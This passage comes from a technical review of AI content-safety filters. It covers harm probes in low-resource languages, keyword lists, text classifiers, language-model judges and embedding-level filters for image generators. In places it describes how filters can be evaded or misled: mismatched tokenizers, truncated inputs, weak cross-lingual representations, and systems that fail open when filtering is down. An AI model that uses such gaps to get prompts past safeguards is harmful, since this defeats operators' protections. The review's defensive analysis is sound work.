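More importantly, the harmful prompts also changed between the two tests, from AdvBench instructions to XSTest questions. Some of the drop could therefore come from the new harmful prompts, although Balani and Panda write that the tests differ only in how well wording separates harmful from harmless prompts. A cleaner comparison would keep the harmful prompts the same and change only the harmless ones.

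The probes were trained on all the English prompts and tested on translations of those same prompts. A probe could therefore score well by matching a translation to an English prompt from its training set, without learning a general idea of harm. This overlap should have raised the scores outside English, which makes the near-chance result in Amharic more striking.

### Translation quality

Poor translations could cause the drop even if the models represent harm well. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and compared the results with the originals using chrF, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences they share.

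Qwen's AUROC fell more in languages with lower chrF (a correlation of −0.75), but this depended heavily on Amharic, which had the worst translations. Without Amharic, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same chrF, about 68, but their AUROCs fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019, respectively.

The researchers also calculated the partial correlation between a language's resource group and its drop, controlling for chrF. It was 0.70 in Qwen and 0.71 in Aya. They report p-values of 0.038 and 0.032, but these match a calculation that doesn't account for the control variable. Accounting for it gives p-values of about 0.056 for Qwen and 0.049 for Aya, so only Aya's is below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

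A similar chrF score also doesn't guarantee that the translations preserve what makes a prompt harmful. The harmless and harmful versions of an XSTest prompt may differ by only a word or two. If a translator took the "Python" in "kill a Python process" to be a snake, translating back into English could restore the original sentence, and only a speaker of the language would notice that the model had received a different request. So the controls make it less likely that translation explains everything, but they don't rule out a substantial contribution.

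### Tokens per word

Tokenizers tend to split text in low-resource languages into many small pieces. For each word of the English original, Qwen's tokenizer used an average of 1.07 tokens in Mandarin, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu. The model then has to combine more pieces to represent a request's meaning, which might weaken the signal at the last token.

Languages with more tokens per word had larger drops, with correlations of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. When Balani and Panda controlled for tokens per word as well as chrF, the correlation between resource group and drop fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was statistically significant. Tokens per word was not a significant predictor either after they controlled for chrF and resource group.

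Hindi only partly fits this explanation. In Qwen, it used about as many tokens per word as Amharic, but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. In Aya, Hindi used only half as many tokens per word as Amharic, so its smaller drop is consistent with the explanation.

Nine languages are too few to separate these causes. The three low-resource languages tend to have many tokens per word and presumably have little training data. A study could get more data by comparing prompts within a language. If extra tokens weaken the signal, Telugu prompts that split into unusually many tokens should be harder to classify than other Telugu prompts of similar length and content.

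### Results for four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) studies Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also wrote versions adapted to local culture, so the wording should be better than in most translated tests.

The researchers measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained in each language:

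retained share = (d_E · d_L) / (d_E · d_E) × 100%

Here d_E is the harmful average minus the harmless average in English, and d_L is the same difference in the other language. In the two-number example, d_E is (3, 4) and the Swahili difference is (1, 3), so the retained share is 15/25, or 60%. This is also the ratio of the score gap in Swahili, 3, to the score gap in English, 5. A negative share means harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones in the other language.

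The table shows the retained share for the literal translations at one layer of each model:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | 1.0% | −0.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | −1.2% | 2.1% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −1.1% | −7.4% |

Except for Swahili in Llama, almost none of the English signal seems to survive. The versions adapted to local culture gave similar results.

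This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Llama and Qwen in Swahili and Amharic. A negative share would usually mean an AUROC below 0.5, but the AUROCs they found were far above that.

The harmless prompts may explain much of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi texts, and those in the other three languages from versions of a multilingual instruction dataset. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore includes differences between datasets, and these vary by language. A model could represent harm the same way in two languages and the retained share could still be low.

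Measuring at only one layer could also miss a signal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) compared English with Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The refusal directions for the two languages were almost at right angles at the layer chosen for English and most similar several layers later. However, harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts were also poorly separated at the earlier layer, with a silhouette score of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for English prompts.

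Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models understand the harmful requests but don't connect them to refusal. They note that the literal and adapted prompts gave almost identical directions, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. But each pair of prompts shares a language and a topic, and the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless prompts from both, so we would expect a high similarity even if the model understood little. They also describe a Swahili reply from Mistral as clear evidence of understanding, but according to the note printed with that example, the model failed to understand one version of the prompt and had limited understanding of the other.

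### Which claims are compatible

Models do represent some information about harm in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues found it using easy negatives, and even Balani and Panda's hard test gave scores well above chance in Swahili and Telugu. But finer distinctions probably transfer less well. Given a Swahili prompt about killing, a model might represent the topic but only weakly represent whether the target is a person or a computer program.

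In that case, lowering the threshold would still make the model refuse more of the harmful requests, but it might also make it refuse many harmless ones with similar wording. Aziz and colleagues wouldn't have seen this because their harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from harmful ones.

It's less clear whether the models lack the finer distinctions altogether. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation itself degrades, but they trained their probes only on English. The models could represent the same distinction in a different direction in Swahili, and a probe trained on English would miss it.

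Schwarz found a similar problem within English. In a modified version of Qwen2.5-7B, a direction learned from broad data had an AUROC of 0.812 on the 70 matched pairs. Classifiers trained on activations from matched pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995 across three models, including that one, so the activations contained information that the direction had missed. But classifiers trained only on the words of matched pairs also reached about 0.95, so even a high score on hard negatives doesn't prove that a model represents harm as such.

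The answer may also vary by language. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B probably has trouble understanding many requests. It refused harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates, the English probe did little better than chance in the hard test, and native speakers found severe corruption in its Amharic replies. In Swahili, weak understanding and a shifted threshold could both contribute. All of these results come from older, small open models and may not apply to the much stronger models now in use.

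### Testing both explanations in Swahili

A better experiment would begin with several hundred harmful requests written by Swahili speakers. The easy test would compare each one with a harmless request on an unrelated topic, and the hard test would compare the same harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same wording. Speakers of Amharic and Spanish would write comparable sets, with Spanish as a check that the method works in a language the model knows well.

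Researchers would first ask the model simple questions about each request to check whether it could identify what the user wanted. They would then train one probe on English and another on the target language, keeping each harmful prompt in the same set, training or test, as its partners. They would try the probes at several layers and compare them with a classifier that uses only the words. They would also record whether the model refused each prompt, counting garbled replies separately.

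If the English probe separates the hard pairs in Swahili but the model still answers the harmful requests, the main problem is that the model doesn't act on the distinction. If only the Swahili probe separates them and clearly beats the word-only classifier, the model represents the distinction, but in a different direction from English. If neither probe works and the model can't answer simple questions about the requests, it probably doesn't understand them well enough to recognise the harm, and moving a threshold won't fix that.

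## Keyword lists and text classifiers

Keyword filters and text classifiers evaluate only the written prompt, so they work the same way whether or not the protected model represents harm internally. The large providers describe both kinds of filter in their documentation.

### How a keyword filter works

A keyword filter first normalises the prompt, usually by converting it to lower case and cleaning up punctuation and accents, so that "Owl!" and "owl" are treated the same. It then searches for every entry on its list and blocks the prompt if it finds one. Substring matching looks for an entry anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word, while whole-word matching counts an entry only if it stands alone.

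Suppose an operator wants to block pictures of birds and lists "owl", "hen", "crow" and "crane":

| Prompt | Bird? | Substring matching | Whole-word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| an owl in a barn | yes | blocked | blocked |
| a bowl in a crowded kitchen | no | blocked | allowed |
| two hens | yes | blocked | allowed |
| a crane on a building site | no | blocked | blocked |
| a rooster at dawn | yes | allowed | allowed |

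Substring matching flags the kitchen prompt because "bowl" contains "owl", "crowded" contains "crow" and "kitchen" contains "hen". Whole-word matching avoids this mistake but misses the plural "hens". The operator can add plurals and "rooster" to the list, but neither method distinguishes "crane" the bird from "crane" the machine, because the spelling is the same. Whole-word matching also relies on spaces, which Chinese and Thai don't put between words.

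More normalisation can catch more spelling variants, but it can also create false matches. If the filter removes spaces, "humming bird" and "hummingbird" match the same entry, but "the nest" becomes "thenest", which contains "hen".

### A research list with 1,082 entries

For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts that lead image generators to produce risky pictures, in 14 categories. They built their own keyword list because existing ones didn't cover that range. They used GPT-4o to pick out keywords from each prompt, and for 11 categories they kept about 20 of the most frequent. For the other three, they listed every name in the prompts, which gave 840 of the list's 1,082 entries (202 for political figures, 440 for logos and 198 for cartoon characters).

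A short keyword list can work for subjects that people describe with very few words. In two categories, a single keyword was enough to find about 90% of the prompts. Names each need their own entry, because an entry for one company doesn't catch another. The logo prompts covered only 200 companies, and the cartoon prompts covered only Disney and Pokémon, so characters from any other studio would get through. The list of politicians also needs updating after every election.

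The keyword list caught 92.9% of the prompts, but its words came from those same prompts. A language model had also rewritten the prompts beforehand, with an instruction to emphasise the category. Ordinary users may describe the same things less directly.

Many of the entries are everyday words, including "bag", "store", "dark", "ants" and "Anna" (a Disney character). If an operator applied all the lists together, "Anna carries a bag home from the store after dark" would match four entries. With substring matching, "caterpillars on plants" would match "pill" and "ants", and "crossword" would match "sword". The collection contains no harmless prompts, so it can't show how often the lists would match them.

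These words are on the list because Zhang and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in risky prompts, but "bag" may be just as common in harmless ones. Ranking words by how much more often they appear in risky prompts than in ordinary ones would probably remove "bag" and keep the more specific terms.

### What word lists do well

Keyword filters are fast. Standard algorithms can search for every keyword in a single pass over the text, so a list of thousands adds almost no delay.

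Keyword lists are also easy to correct. Microsoft lets customers of its AI platform create lists of up to 10,000 terms, as exact text or as patterns, and a new term takes effect in about five minutes. By contrast, Liu and colleagues point out that a classifier needs retraining before it can block a new concept, such as the name of a newly elected president.

The operator can find out exactly why a keyword filter blocked a prompt. Microsoft's error message identifies the list responsible ("pizza" in the documentation's example), though with a long list, a developer might still have to search for the entry that matched.

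These strengths matter most when the operator wants to block a particular string. The Amazon Web Services guide *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* suggests using word filters for profanity and the names of competitors or products. A competitor's name has few synonyms, so a list can cover it well.

### How a text classifier reaches a score

A text classifier splits the prompt into tokens with its own tokenizer, and its encoder computes a vector for each token. Many small classifiers use DistilBERT, a compact encoder that can compute each token's vector using the words before and after it. The vector for a marker at the start of the text can therefore summarize the whole text, whereas CLIP needs a marker at the end.

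The last layer turns the summary vector h into one number for each label, by multiplying the entries by learned weights and adding a constant:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

With two labels, the classifier converts the two numbers into a probability:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe))

If a prompt gets 1.5 for "unsafe" and −0.5 for "safe", the difference is 2 and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block this prompt, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would allow it.

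A classifier can also produce several scores from the same vector. *ComfyUI Junior Prompt Safety Classifier (v0.7 Draft)* describes a DistilBERT model that scores image prompts separately for areas such as nudity, violence and drugs. An operator could then be stricter about one area than another.

Small classifiers need little computing power. *Content Moderation Model*, which describes one person's DistilBERT prototype, reports an average of 237 milliseconds per text on an ordinary processor. At that speed, checking 4 billion prompts a week would take about 1,600 processors running continuously. The prototype classified 95% of texts correctly but found only 60% of the toxic ones.

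### The encoder behind the "NSFW text classifier"

Researchers who test image filters often use a free model called the NSFW ("not safe for work") text classifier, but sources disagree about its encoder. Zhang and colleagues write that it classifies features from CLIP's text encoder. If so, the classifier would use the same kind of vectors as early versions of Stable Diffusion and would be closer to an embedding-level filter.

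The developer's description, michellejieli's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, calls the model DistilRoBERTa in the title and DistilBERT in the text. The configuration file, michellejieli's *NSFW_text_classifier / config.json*, specifies DistilBERT, with 6 layers, a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and a limit of 512 tokens per input, while CLIP's text encoder has 12 layers and a limit of 77 tokens. A repackaged version, Spark NLP's *English nsfw_text_classifier_pipeline pipeline DistilBertForSequenceClassification from michellejieli* (2025), also uses DistilBERT. The model is therefore an ordinary text classifier that shares nothing with the image generator.

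The training data may matter even more than the encoder. michellejieli trained the model on 14,317 Reddit posts to recognise "inappropriate and unprofessional" text. The example in the description is a sarcastic remark about someone humiliating themselves in public, which the model labels NSFW with a score of 0.999. The remark is rude, but an image generator probably wouldn't draw anything forbidden from it. A politely worded description of a forbidden picture might look much less like the posts the model learned to flag.

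### Two tokenizers, two readings

Tokenizers trained on different text can split the same word differently. If someone asks for a "snowlark", an invented bird, the image generator's tokenizer might split the word into "snow" and "lark", while the classifier's tokenizer splits it into "snow", "la" and "rk". The generator's encoder then receives the name of a real bird, but the classifier receives two fragments that occur in many unrelated words. The classifier could still recognise the fragments together, but only if it had learned that combination during training.

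The two encoders can assign different meanings to identical tokens because they were trained on different data. CLIP was trained to match captions with pictures, and DistilBERT was trained on text alone. DistilBERT's training gives a classifier no particular basis for predicting that "a pool by a table" will produce an image of a pool table.

Length limits can also differ. A classifier with a shorter limit than the generator's encoder can approve a prompt without processing the end.

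The two readings often overlap. In tests of deliberate evasion, Zhang and colleagues found that the NSFW classifier caught many altered prompts that the word list missed, but did worse on indirect descriptions.

### Learning cues from labelled examples

Developers train a classifier on prompts that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the classifier is never given the policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Any feature that helps predict the label can affect the score, even if it has nothing to do with the reason for the policy.

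Suppose the training set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 90 of which contain "knife", and 1,000 harmless prompts, 10 of which do. If the classifier relied on that word alone, it would learn to give any prompt containing it a score of 0.9, because 90 of the 100 training prompts with the word are harmful. Now suppose that only one in a thousand prompts on the actual service is harmful, and that "knife" is as common within each group as before. Out of a million prompts, the word would appear in 90 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, most of which might be about cooking. Fewer than 1% of the prompts scoring 0.9 would then be harmful.

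A text classifier uses the whole sentence, so it can learn that "knife" is less worrying alongside "chef" and "tomatoes". But it needs harmless training examples that contain "knife", which is why the Qwen Team trained its guard model on pairs of prompts with similar wording. Microsoft's documentation gives an example of a request that triggered the filters, a harmless sentence about chopping tomatoes to practise "your knife skills".

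Users also report false alarms that seem to be caused by such cues. Müller (2025) asked for help on Microsoft's support forum because the self-harm filter was blocking clinical psychology transcripts, which naturally contain self-harm vocabulary even though their purpose is treatment.

In another case, the user mkcoder reported in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, on a Google forum, that a request for a close-up of "John Smith", a man with short brown hair and a sharp suit, returned an error code. According to a Google Cloud table, that code means the filter detected a celebrity in the prompt. Several well-known people have been called John Smith, so the name may have triggered the filter, although nothing in the prompt suggests that the user meant any of them. Individual complaints like these show that the errors occur, but not how often.

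### Language models as judges

An operator can avoid some of these problems by giving a language model the written policy along with the prompt and asking whether the prompt breaks the rules. OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A developer can change the policy by editing the text instead of collecting new examples and retraining, so this approach recovers some of the flexibility of a word list.

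The main drawback is the amount of computation required. TechInformed reports that the smaller model fits on a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, but it still has to generate its reasoning for every prompt. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computation in some of its launches. The larger model isn't necessarily worth the extra computation. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the two sizes had almost identical F1 scores on two sets of labelled text.

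For some subjects, OpenAI reduces the cost by running small classifiers first and sending only the relevant content to the judge. Suppose the judge costs 100 times as much per prompt as the classifier. If the classifier passes on 2% of prompts, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units, compared with 100 for judging everything. However, the judge can't catch harmful prompts that the classifier misses. If the classifier passes on 95% of harmful prompts and the judge flags 90% of those, the combined detection rate is only about 86%. The classifier should therefore have a low threshold for passing prompts on, since the judge can clear the harmless ones.

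OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a judge working from the policy alone. A judge also has its own tokenizer and encoder, so it may interpret the prompt as well as a careful human reader does and still fail to predict what the image generator will draw.

### What providers say they run

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check both the prompt and the output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each category as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filters for text models block content graded medium or above. Those for image models also block content graded low, according to Microsoft's documentation for its model catalogue.

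If the filtering system is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and includes an error message in the response. This keeps the service running, but a developer whose program doesn't check for that message could mistake an unfiltered reply for an approved one.

Amazon offers classifiers alongside its exact-match word filters. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a version of the classifiers that, according to AWS, handles typing errors and supports up to 60 languages.

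For image generation, Google Cloud distinguishes between a refusal by the model and a block by a separate filter. Its error codes show which checks apply to the prompt and which to the picture. Sexual content, violence and hate have codes for both. The code for an unwanted face applies only to the picture, which makes sense because a generator can add people who aren't in the prompt. "Dangerous content" has a code only for the prompt, so that check depends on the text, although checks for other categories may catch some dangerous pictures.

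OpenAI seems to be moving from text classifiers towards language-model judges. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes text classifiers that can refuse a request before generation begins. For the later Images 2.5, OpenAI describes this step as policy checks by a language model. OpenAI also acknowledges, in its July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6, that its stronger cybersecurity safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

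The Images 2.0 document also shows how often violations can be caught from the prompt alone. OpenAI ran the generator on prompts written to produce forbidden images, then checked which of the resulting violations its filters would have caught. In the standard mode, the prompt check flagged 529 of 685 violations, or 77%. In "thinking" mode, where the model can search the web and reason about the request before drawing, it flagged only 222 of 464, or 48%.

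This doesn't necessarily mean the prompt check worked less well in thinking mode. OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, which may have removed the most obvious cases and left the harder ones. Violations that the prompt check missed fell from 5.0% of all generated images to 3.5%. But the model's reasoning and searches could also have added forbidden details that weren't in the prompt, which a filter that reads only the user's text couldn't have found.

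## Filters that read the model's own vectors

An embedding-level filter judges a prompt by the vectors that the protected model itself uses. Write E(x) for the table of numbers that the encoder computes for a prompt x, and let the filter's verdict be some function g of that table. Then:

if E(x) = E(y), then g(E(x)) = g(E(y))

A filter that reads the image model's own vectors gives the same result for any two prompts with the same vectors, however different they look to a person. It would receive the invented bird "snowlark" as "snow" and "lark", just as the generator does. The filter also does not receive any words that the encoder cuts off.

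Two different prompts almost never produce identical tables, though, so operators need the filter to give similar verdicts to prompts with similar effects. The formula doesn't guarantee that it will. Whether it does depends on which vectors the filter uses and how its developers trained it.

### Matching concepts instead of words

Liu and colleagues designed Latent Guard to work like a word list that matches meanings. The operator supplies a list of forbidden concepts, and the filter blocks a prompt if it comes too close to any of them.

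Comparing a whole prompt with a single concept works poorly, because every other word in the prompt also affects the result. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trainable layer on top of CLIP's text encoder. The layer uses cross-attention, in which the tokens of one text draw on the tokens of another:

h(p, c) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

The layer computes Q from the concept c, and K and V from the prompt p. It multiplies vectors of length d, and softmax turns the products into weights that add up to 1.

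Suppose an operator wants to block birds and boats, and the prompt is "a robin on a fence". For the concept "bird", the layer might give "robin" a weight of 0.8 and divide the rest among the other words, so the result would consist mostly of "robin". For "boat", no word would stand out. The prompt therefore gets a different vector for each concept. A second small layer computes a vector h(c) for the concept alone, and the filter applies this rule:

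block p if cos(h(c), h(p, c)) > t for at least one concept c

The operator can compute the concept vectors in advance. With 578 concepts, the check took about one millisecond per prompt.

### Training with harmless twins

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts containing each forbidden concept, then rewrite each prompt to remove the concept. In the bird example, "a robin on a fence" might become "a kitten on a fence". The collection has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. The researchers trained on 578 of the concepts and kept the other 145 for testing.

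Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls a concept towards the prompt that contains it and pushes it away from other prompts. In its standard form, the loss for one concept is:

L = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sₙ/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the concept and its own prompt, each sₙ is its similarity to one of the other prompts, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences.

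Suppose τ is 0.1 and "bird" has a similarity of 0.6 to the robin prompt, 0.5 to the kitten prompt and 0.1 to a prompt about a boat. The loss is 0.32. Without the kitten prompt it would be 0.007, so training would have almost nothing to correct, even though the layer barely distinguishes a robin from a kitten on the same fence.

The table shows how the AUROC changed when the researchers removed parts of the design. In the synonym tests, a language model replaced the forbidden word with another word for the same thing.

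| Version | Trained concepts | Trained concepts, synonyms | New concepts | New concepts, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.944 | 0.913 |
| Without cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.947 | 0.896 |
| Without harmless twins | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.813 | 0.611 |

On this ordinary text, cross-attention made little difference, but the harmless twins were essential for recognising synonyms. The full design recognised synonyms about as well for new concepts as for trained ones, so an operator can add a concept without retraining.

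However, the twins differ from the originals in more than the concept. The paper describes them as the same text with the harmful concept removed, but the language model was instructed to write "a very positive statement". The layer could therefore have learned partly from the prompts' cheerful tone. The harmless test prompts were generated with the same instruction, so this would raise the scores in the table. It would also make the third row look worse, because that version was not trained on such prompts. On a separate collection, Unsafe Diffusion, the full design had an AUROC of 0.873.

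Latent Guard still depends on its list of concepts. Removing half of them lowered its accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion from 79% to 60%.

### Scoring the end-of-text vector

SafeGuider, by Qi and colleagues, uses a three-layer network instead of a list. The network takes the 768 numbers of the end-of-text vector, which summarises the prompt in CLIP, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the image model.

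The researchers trained the classifier on about 80% of a set of 19,860 prompts and tested it on the rest. The harmless prompts were 9,275 image captions. Of the harmful prompts, 8,585 avoid explicit words and 2,000 contain strings of odd symbols. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless captions in the test set and 0.15% of captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

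These false alarm rates are very low, but most photo captions are easy to recognise as harmless. The training data included a few harder cases, such as the bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", but the researchers didn't report results for them separately.

Attackers who knew exactly how SafeGuider worked rarely obtained a forbidden picture, because changes that got a prompt past the classifier usually also removed the forbidden content.

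### Editing the prompt instead of refusing it

A filter that works on vectors can also change them by editing the prompt. When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it removes one token at a time, encodes what remains and checks how much the safety score rises. It then searches for a combination of removals that raises the score to 0.8 while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original prompt.

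If birds were forbidden, removing "robin" from "a robin on a snowy fence" might be enough, and the user would still get a picture of a snowy fence. A false alarm then removes a detail instead of blocking the whole picture. But the search is slow. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the complete system added about 12 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.04 seconds for the classifier alone.

Embedding Sanitizer, by Qiu and colleagues, changes the vectors directly and leaves the words alone. For each token, one network estimates the harmful part of the vector and another gives that part a score between 0 and 1. The system then subtracts:

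new vector = old vector − α × score × harmful part

The operator sets α, which is 3 by default. Suppose a token has the vector (6, 5) and a harmful part of (1, 2). With a score of 0.05, the new vector is (5.85, 4.7), which is close to the original. With a score of 0.64, it is (4.08, 1.16).

The scores for "suit" in "formal suit" and "birthday suit" differ because the encoder has already mixed the neighbouring word into the vector for "suit". This mixing can also affect harmless words, such as "person", which scored 0.62 in "a nude person".

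Qiu and colleagues trained the system on only seven word pairs, such as "violent" and "peaceful". They inserted the first word of a pair into random strings of tokens, then trained the system to produce the vectors that the second word would have given. The system also gave high scores to some synonyms that weren't in the pairs, but this depended on cleaning the target vectors during training as well, since a random string could already contain a synonym. Without this cleaning, the score for one synonym fell from 0.44 to 0.03.

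On I2P, a collection of human-written prompts, the sanitizer reduced detected inappropriate content by an average of 75% across seven categories. Harmless pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before. An operator would still need another check for the inappropriate content that remained.

### Blocking, editing or passing a prompt

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these responses. It averages all the encoder's token vectors and passes the result to a small classifier, which grades the prompt separately for pornography, gore and five restricted cartoon characters. It then blocks the worst prompts, edits the vectors of other risky prompts and leaves the rest unchanged.

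To edit a prompt, InGuard computes vectors for forbidden concepts and treats them as directions to remove. If vectors had only two numbers and the forbidden direction corresponded to the first, removing it would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). The system then replaces each token in turn, encodes the prompt again and measures how much of the averaged vector lies outside the forbidden directions. If birds are forbidden and replacing "robin" leaves more of the vector outside those directions than replacing other words does, "robin" probably contributed the bird content.

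The ratio r compares this amount for one token with the average for the others. It determines how much of the token's original vector InGuard replaces with the edited one:

share replaced = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − 1 − α)/τ))

With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, a word with r = 1.2 has 88% of its vector replaced, and an average word with r = 1 has 12% replaced. An all-or-nothing cutoff would leave a word just below the threshold untouched and fully replace one just above it.

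Across five current generators, editing turned 30% to 68% of unsafe results into safe ones. Because many remained unsafe, InGuard also estimates the finished picture about halfway through generation and stops if a second classifier flags it. With the complete system, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests had safe results, counting blocked requests as safe, compared with 44% to 57% without a filter. The system blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests.

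### Translating vectors back into words

All of these filters return numbers, which people can't easily check. GuardT2I, which Qi and colleagues describe briefly, instead uses a language model to translate the encoder's vectors back into ordinary text, so that harmful intent becomes visible even if the original prompt looked innocent.

If this worked for "uccoisegeljaros", the translation would be something like "birds", which a moderator could read and even a simple word list could match. This would directly address the gap between human-readable meaning and encoder meaning, because the operator would see a description of what the image model receives.

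A language model can misinterpret the vectors and still write a fluent translation, and a moderator who saw only the translation couldn't detect the error. Comparing the translation with the finished picture for a sample of prompts would show how often this happens. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GuardT2I also blocked 73% of harmless captions from one collection and 48% from another.

### Finding the layer where translations agree

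Language models don't hand over one finished table of vectors as a separate text encoder does. They compute new vectors at every layer, so a filter's developers must choose which layer to use. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, chose the layer where sentences and their translations are most alike, hoping that a classifier trained there would work across languages. They scored each layer by:

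U = average cos(sentence, its translation) − average cos(sentence, translation of another sentence)

The second term is necessary because some layers give all sentences similar vectors. If translations have an average similarity of 0.95 at one layer and unrelated sentences have 0.93, U is 0.02. At another layer, with averages of 0.8 and 0.5, U is 0.3, so similarity there is a much better guide to whether two sentences share a meaning.

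In Llama 3.3 70B, the score was highest at layer 57 of 81. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the prompt's tokens at that layer and trained a small classifier on the averages. They translated 2,800 English examples, half harmful and half harmless, into 52 other languages and 20 ciphers. They trained the classifier on only half of the languages and ciphers.

The classifier's accuracy depended on the layer used. On four collections of toxic and harmless text, it was right 73% of the time at layer 57, compared with 64% at layer 10, 68% at layer 75 and 59% at the last layer. The researchers compared only these four layers, so the results don't show whether layer 57 is better than others nearby, such as layer 50.

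### What the 86% accuracy covers

Verma and colleagues report that the classifier averaged 86% accuracy on six multilingual collections. On seven English collections that they translated, it averaged 85% overall and 82% on the languages and ciphers left out of its training. The classifier therefore worked well in languages for which it had no safety examples.

However, nine of these 13 collections seem to contain only harmful prompts, because a competing guard that flagged almost nothing scored close to 0% on them and between 39% and 50% on the other four. Accuracy on those nine is the detection rate, and OMNIGUARD's was between 87% and 95%. On the four that also contain harmless texts, its accuracy was between 69% and 77%.

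The researchers don't report a false alarm rate, so it's unclear how many of these errors were harmless texts that the classifier flagged. The results also don't show whether the classifier can tell apart requests with nearly the same wording. On that test, Balani and Panda's English-trained probes did little better than guessing in Amharic.

The same method also worked with models that process images or speech. The researchers chose the layer where the vectors for an image and its caption, or a recording and its transcript, were most similar. Average accuracy was 88% for images and 93% for audio.

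### Closeness is not harm

Embedding-level filters can fail because two texts may have similar vectors for reasons unrelated to the operator's rules. For example, "a robin in a garden" and "a garden with no birds" differ mainly in whether a bird is present, which is the feature that matters to an operator who blocks birds.

Liu and colleagues tested CLIP's unmodified vectors by comparing prompts directly with the forbidden concepts. The AUROC was 0.587 on synonyms and 0.299 on harmful prompts from I2P tested against ordinary photo captions. The harmful prompts were usually less similar to the forbidden concepts than the captions were, perhaps because I2P prompts contain many words about style and composition.

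A plot of CLIP's vectors in the same study shows safe and unsafe prompts mixed together. Qi and colleagues also plotted CLIP's end-of-text vectors, but found clearly separate groups. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. Liu and colleagues' safe prompts were rewritten versions of the unsafe ones, often about the same subject. Qi and colleagues took their harmless and harmful prompts from different collections, so the groups could differ in style as well as harmfulness. This makes the clear separation weaker evidence that CLIP represents harm than it appears.

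CLIP's vectors contain some usable information about harm. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier on them, without a concept list, and it was right 74% of the time on Unsafe Diffusion. The main problem seems to be that similarity to a concept is a poor way to extract that information.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing each prompt with examples of both harmful and harmless prompts, after a small network has adjusted CLIP's vectors to separate the two groups better. Suppose the prompt about dresses in "nude tones" has a similarity of 0.7 to the nearest harmful examples and 0.8 to the nearest harmless ones. A filter that used only the harmful examples, with a threshold of 0.65, would block it, while one that compared the two numbers would let it through. The comparison works only if the harmless examples include something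 similar, so the filter could still block an innocent prompt on an unusual subject.

### Labels that come from the text

A filter that reads the protected model's vectors can still judge human-readable meaning instead of encoder meaning, because its classifier learns from labels. If people or language models label prompts by reading them, the classifier learns to predict human-readable meaning from the vectors. For example, a FLUX model drew a zebra crossing for the prompt about a zebra near a bus station. Anyone labeling the text for a filter that blocks animals would mark it forbidden, although its vectors lead to a picture without an animal.

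*InGuard* reports two very different false alarm rates for its prompt classifier, one based on the text of the prompts and one based on the pictures. The classifier flagged 4% to 7% of the prompts that a language model had labeled harmless, depending on the generator. It flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe image. Many prompts that described something forbidden didn't lead to a forbidden picture.

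Liu and colleagues found something similar when they gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the 8,172 harmful prompts in one of their test sets. Automatic detectors flagged only 1,896 of the pictures, or 23%, though they may have missed some harmful ones because their developers built them for real photographs.

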